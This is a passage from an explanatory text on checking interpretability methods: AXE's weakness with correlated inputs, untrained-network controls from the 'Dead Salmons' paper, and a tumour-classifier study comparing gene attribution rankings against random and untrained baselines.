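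AXE can fail to distinguish an input the model uses from another that closely tracks it. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, the model is *f* = *x*₁, and a second input, *x*₂, always equals *x*₁ in the data. An explanation that names *x*₂ predicts the output perfectly, so AXE grades it as highly as the correct one. Changing one input at a time shows that only *x*₁ affects the output. AXE might likewise miss a deceptive explanation that blamed postcode if postcode closely tracked race. The harmless inputs in the experiment were much weaker proxies, with grades of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.96 to 1.00 for race or sex.

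### Untrained networks as a control

Researchers can also check an explanation by repeating the analysis on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found apparent responses to emotion. The paper describes a similar test on a language model with random weights. A small classifier trained on the model's internal activations still predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. A better-than-chance result is therefore not enough to show that an analysis has found something the network learned.

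Grundy (2026), in *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, applied this control to a network that recognises 33 types of tumour with 93.1% accuracy from the activity of 60,660 genes. For each tumour type, Grundy replaced the values of the ten highest-ranked genes and measured the fall in the classification margin, which is the lead of the network's answer over the alternatives. The margin is in logits, the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities.

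| Ranking of the genes | Fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 29.3 |
| Slope times input | 28.6 |
| Slope times input or similar, from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity of the gene | 17.1 |
| Slope alone | under 1 |
| Random genes with matching activity | under 1 |

The slope-times-input ranking does much better than random genes, and training clearly improves it, adding about 9 logits to the fall. However, a ranking from an untrained network achieves 70% of the same fall, and picking the most active genes achieves 60%. One likely reason is that multiplying by the input favours very active genes even if the slopes are random, and the most active genes in a tumour often identify its tissue.

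The untrained network would have been even harder to distinguish using the more common check, biological plausibility, because its top genes also had significant links to known gene sets and matched the right tissues. Grundy concludes that such links alone cannot show that an explanation reflects the classifier.

In a one-variable test, the changed input is the right answer whether or not the network has been trained, so a good attribution method should pass on an untrained network as well as on a trained one. An untrained network is needed as a control when the claim is instead about what the network has learned, such as which genes distinguish a tumour.

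Because the gene study replaces ten genes at once, it cannot show how much each one matters. As with the parallel valves, several genes may carry the same information about a tissue, so replacing any one of them would change little. The selected genes also varied between networks with different random starting points. The average overlap between two sets, measured as shared genes divided by all genes in either set, was 0.23. Two sets of equal size with this overlap share about 37% of their genes.
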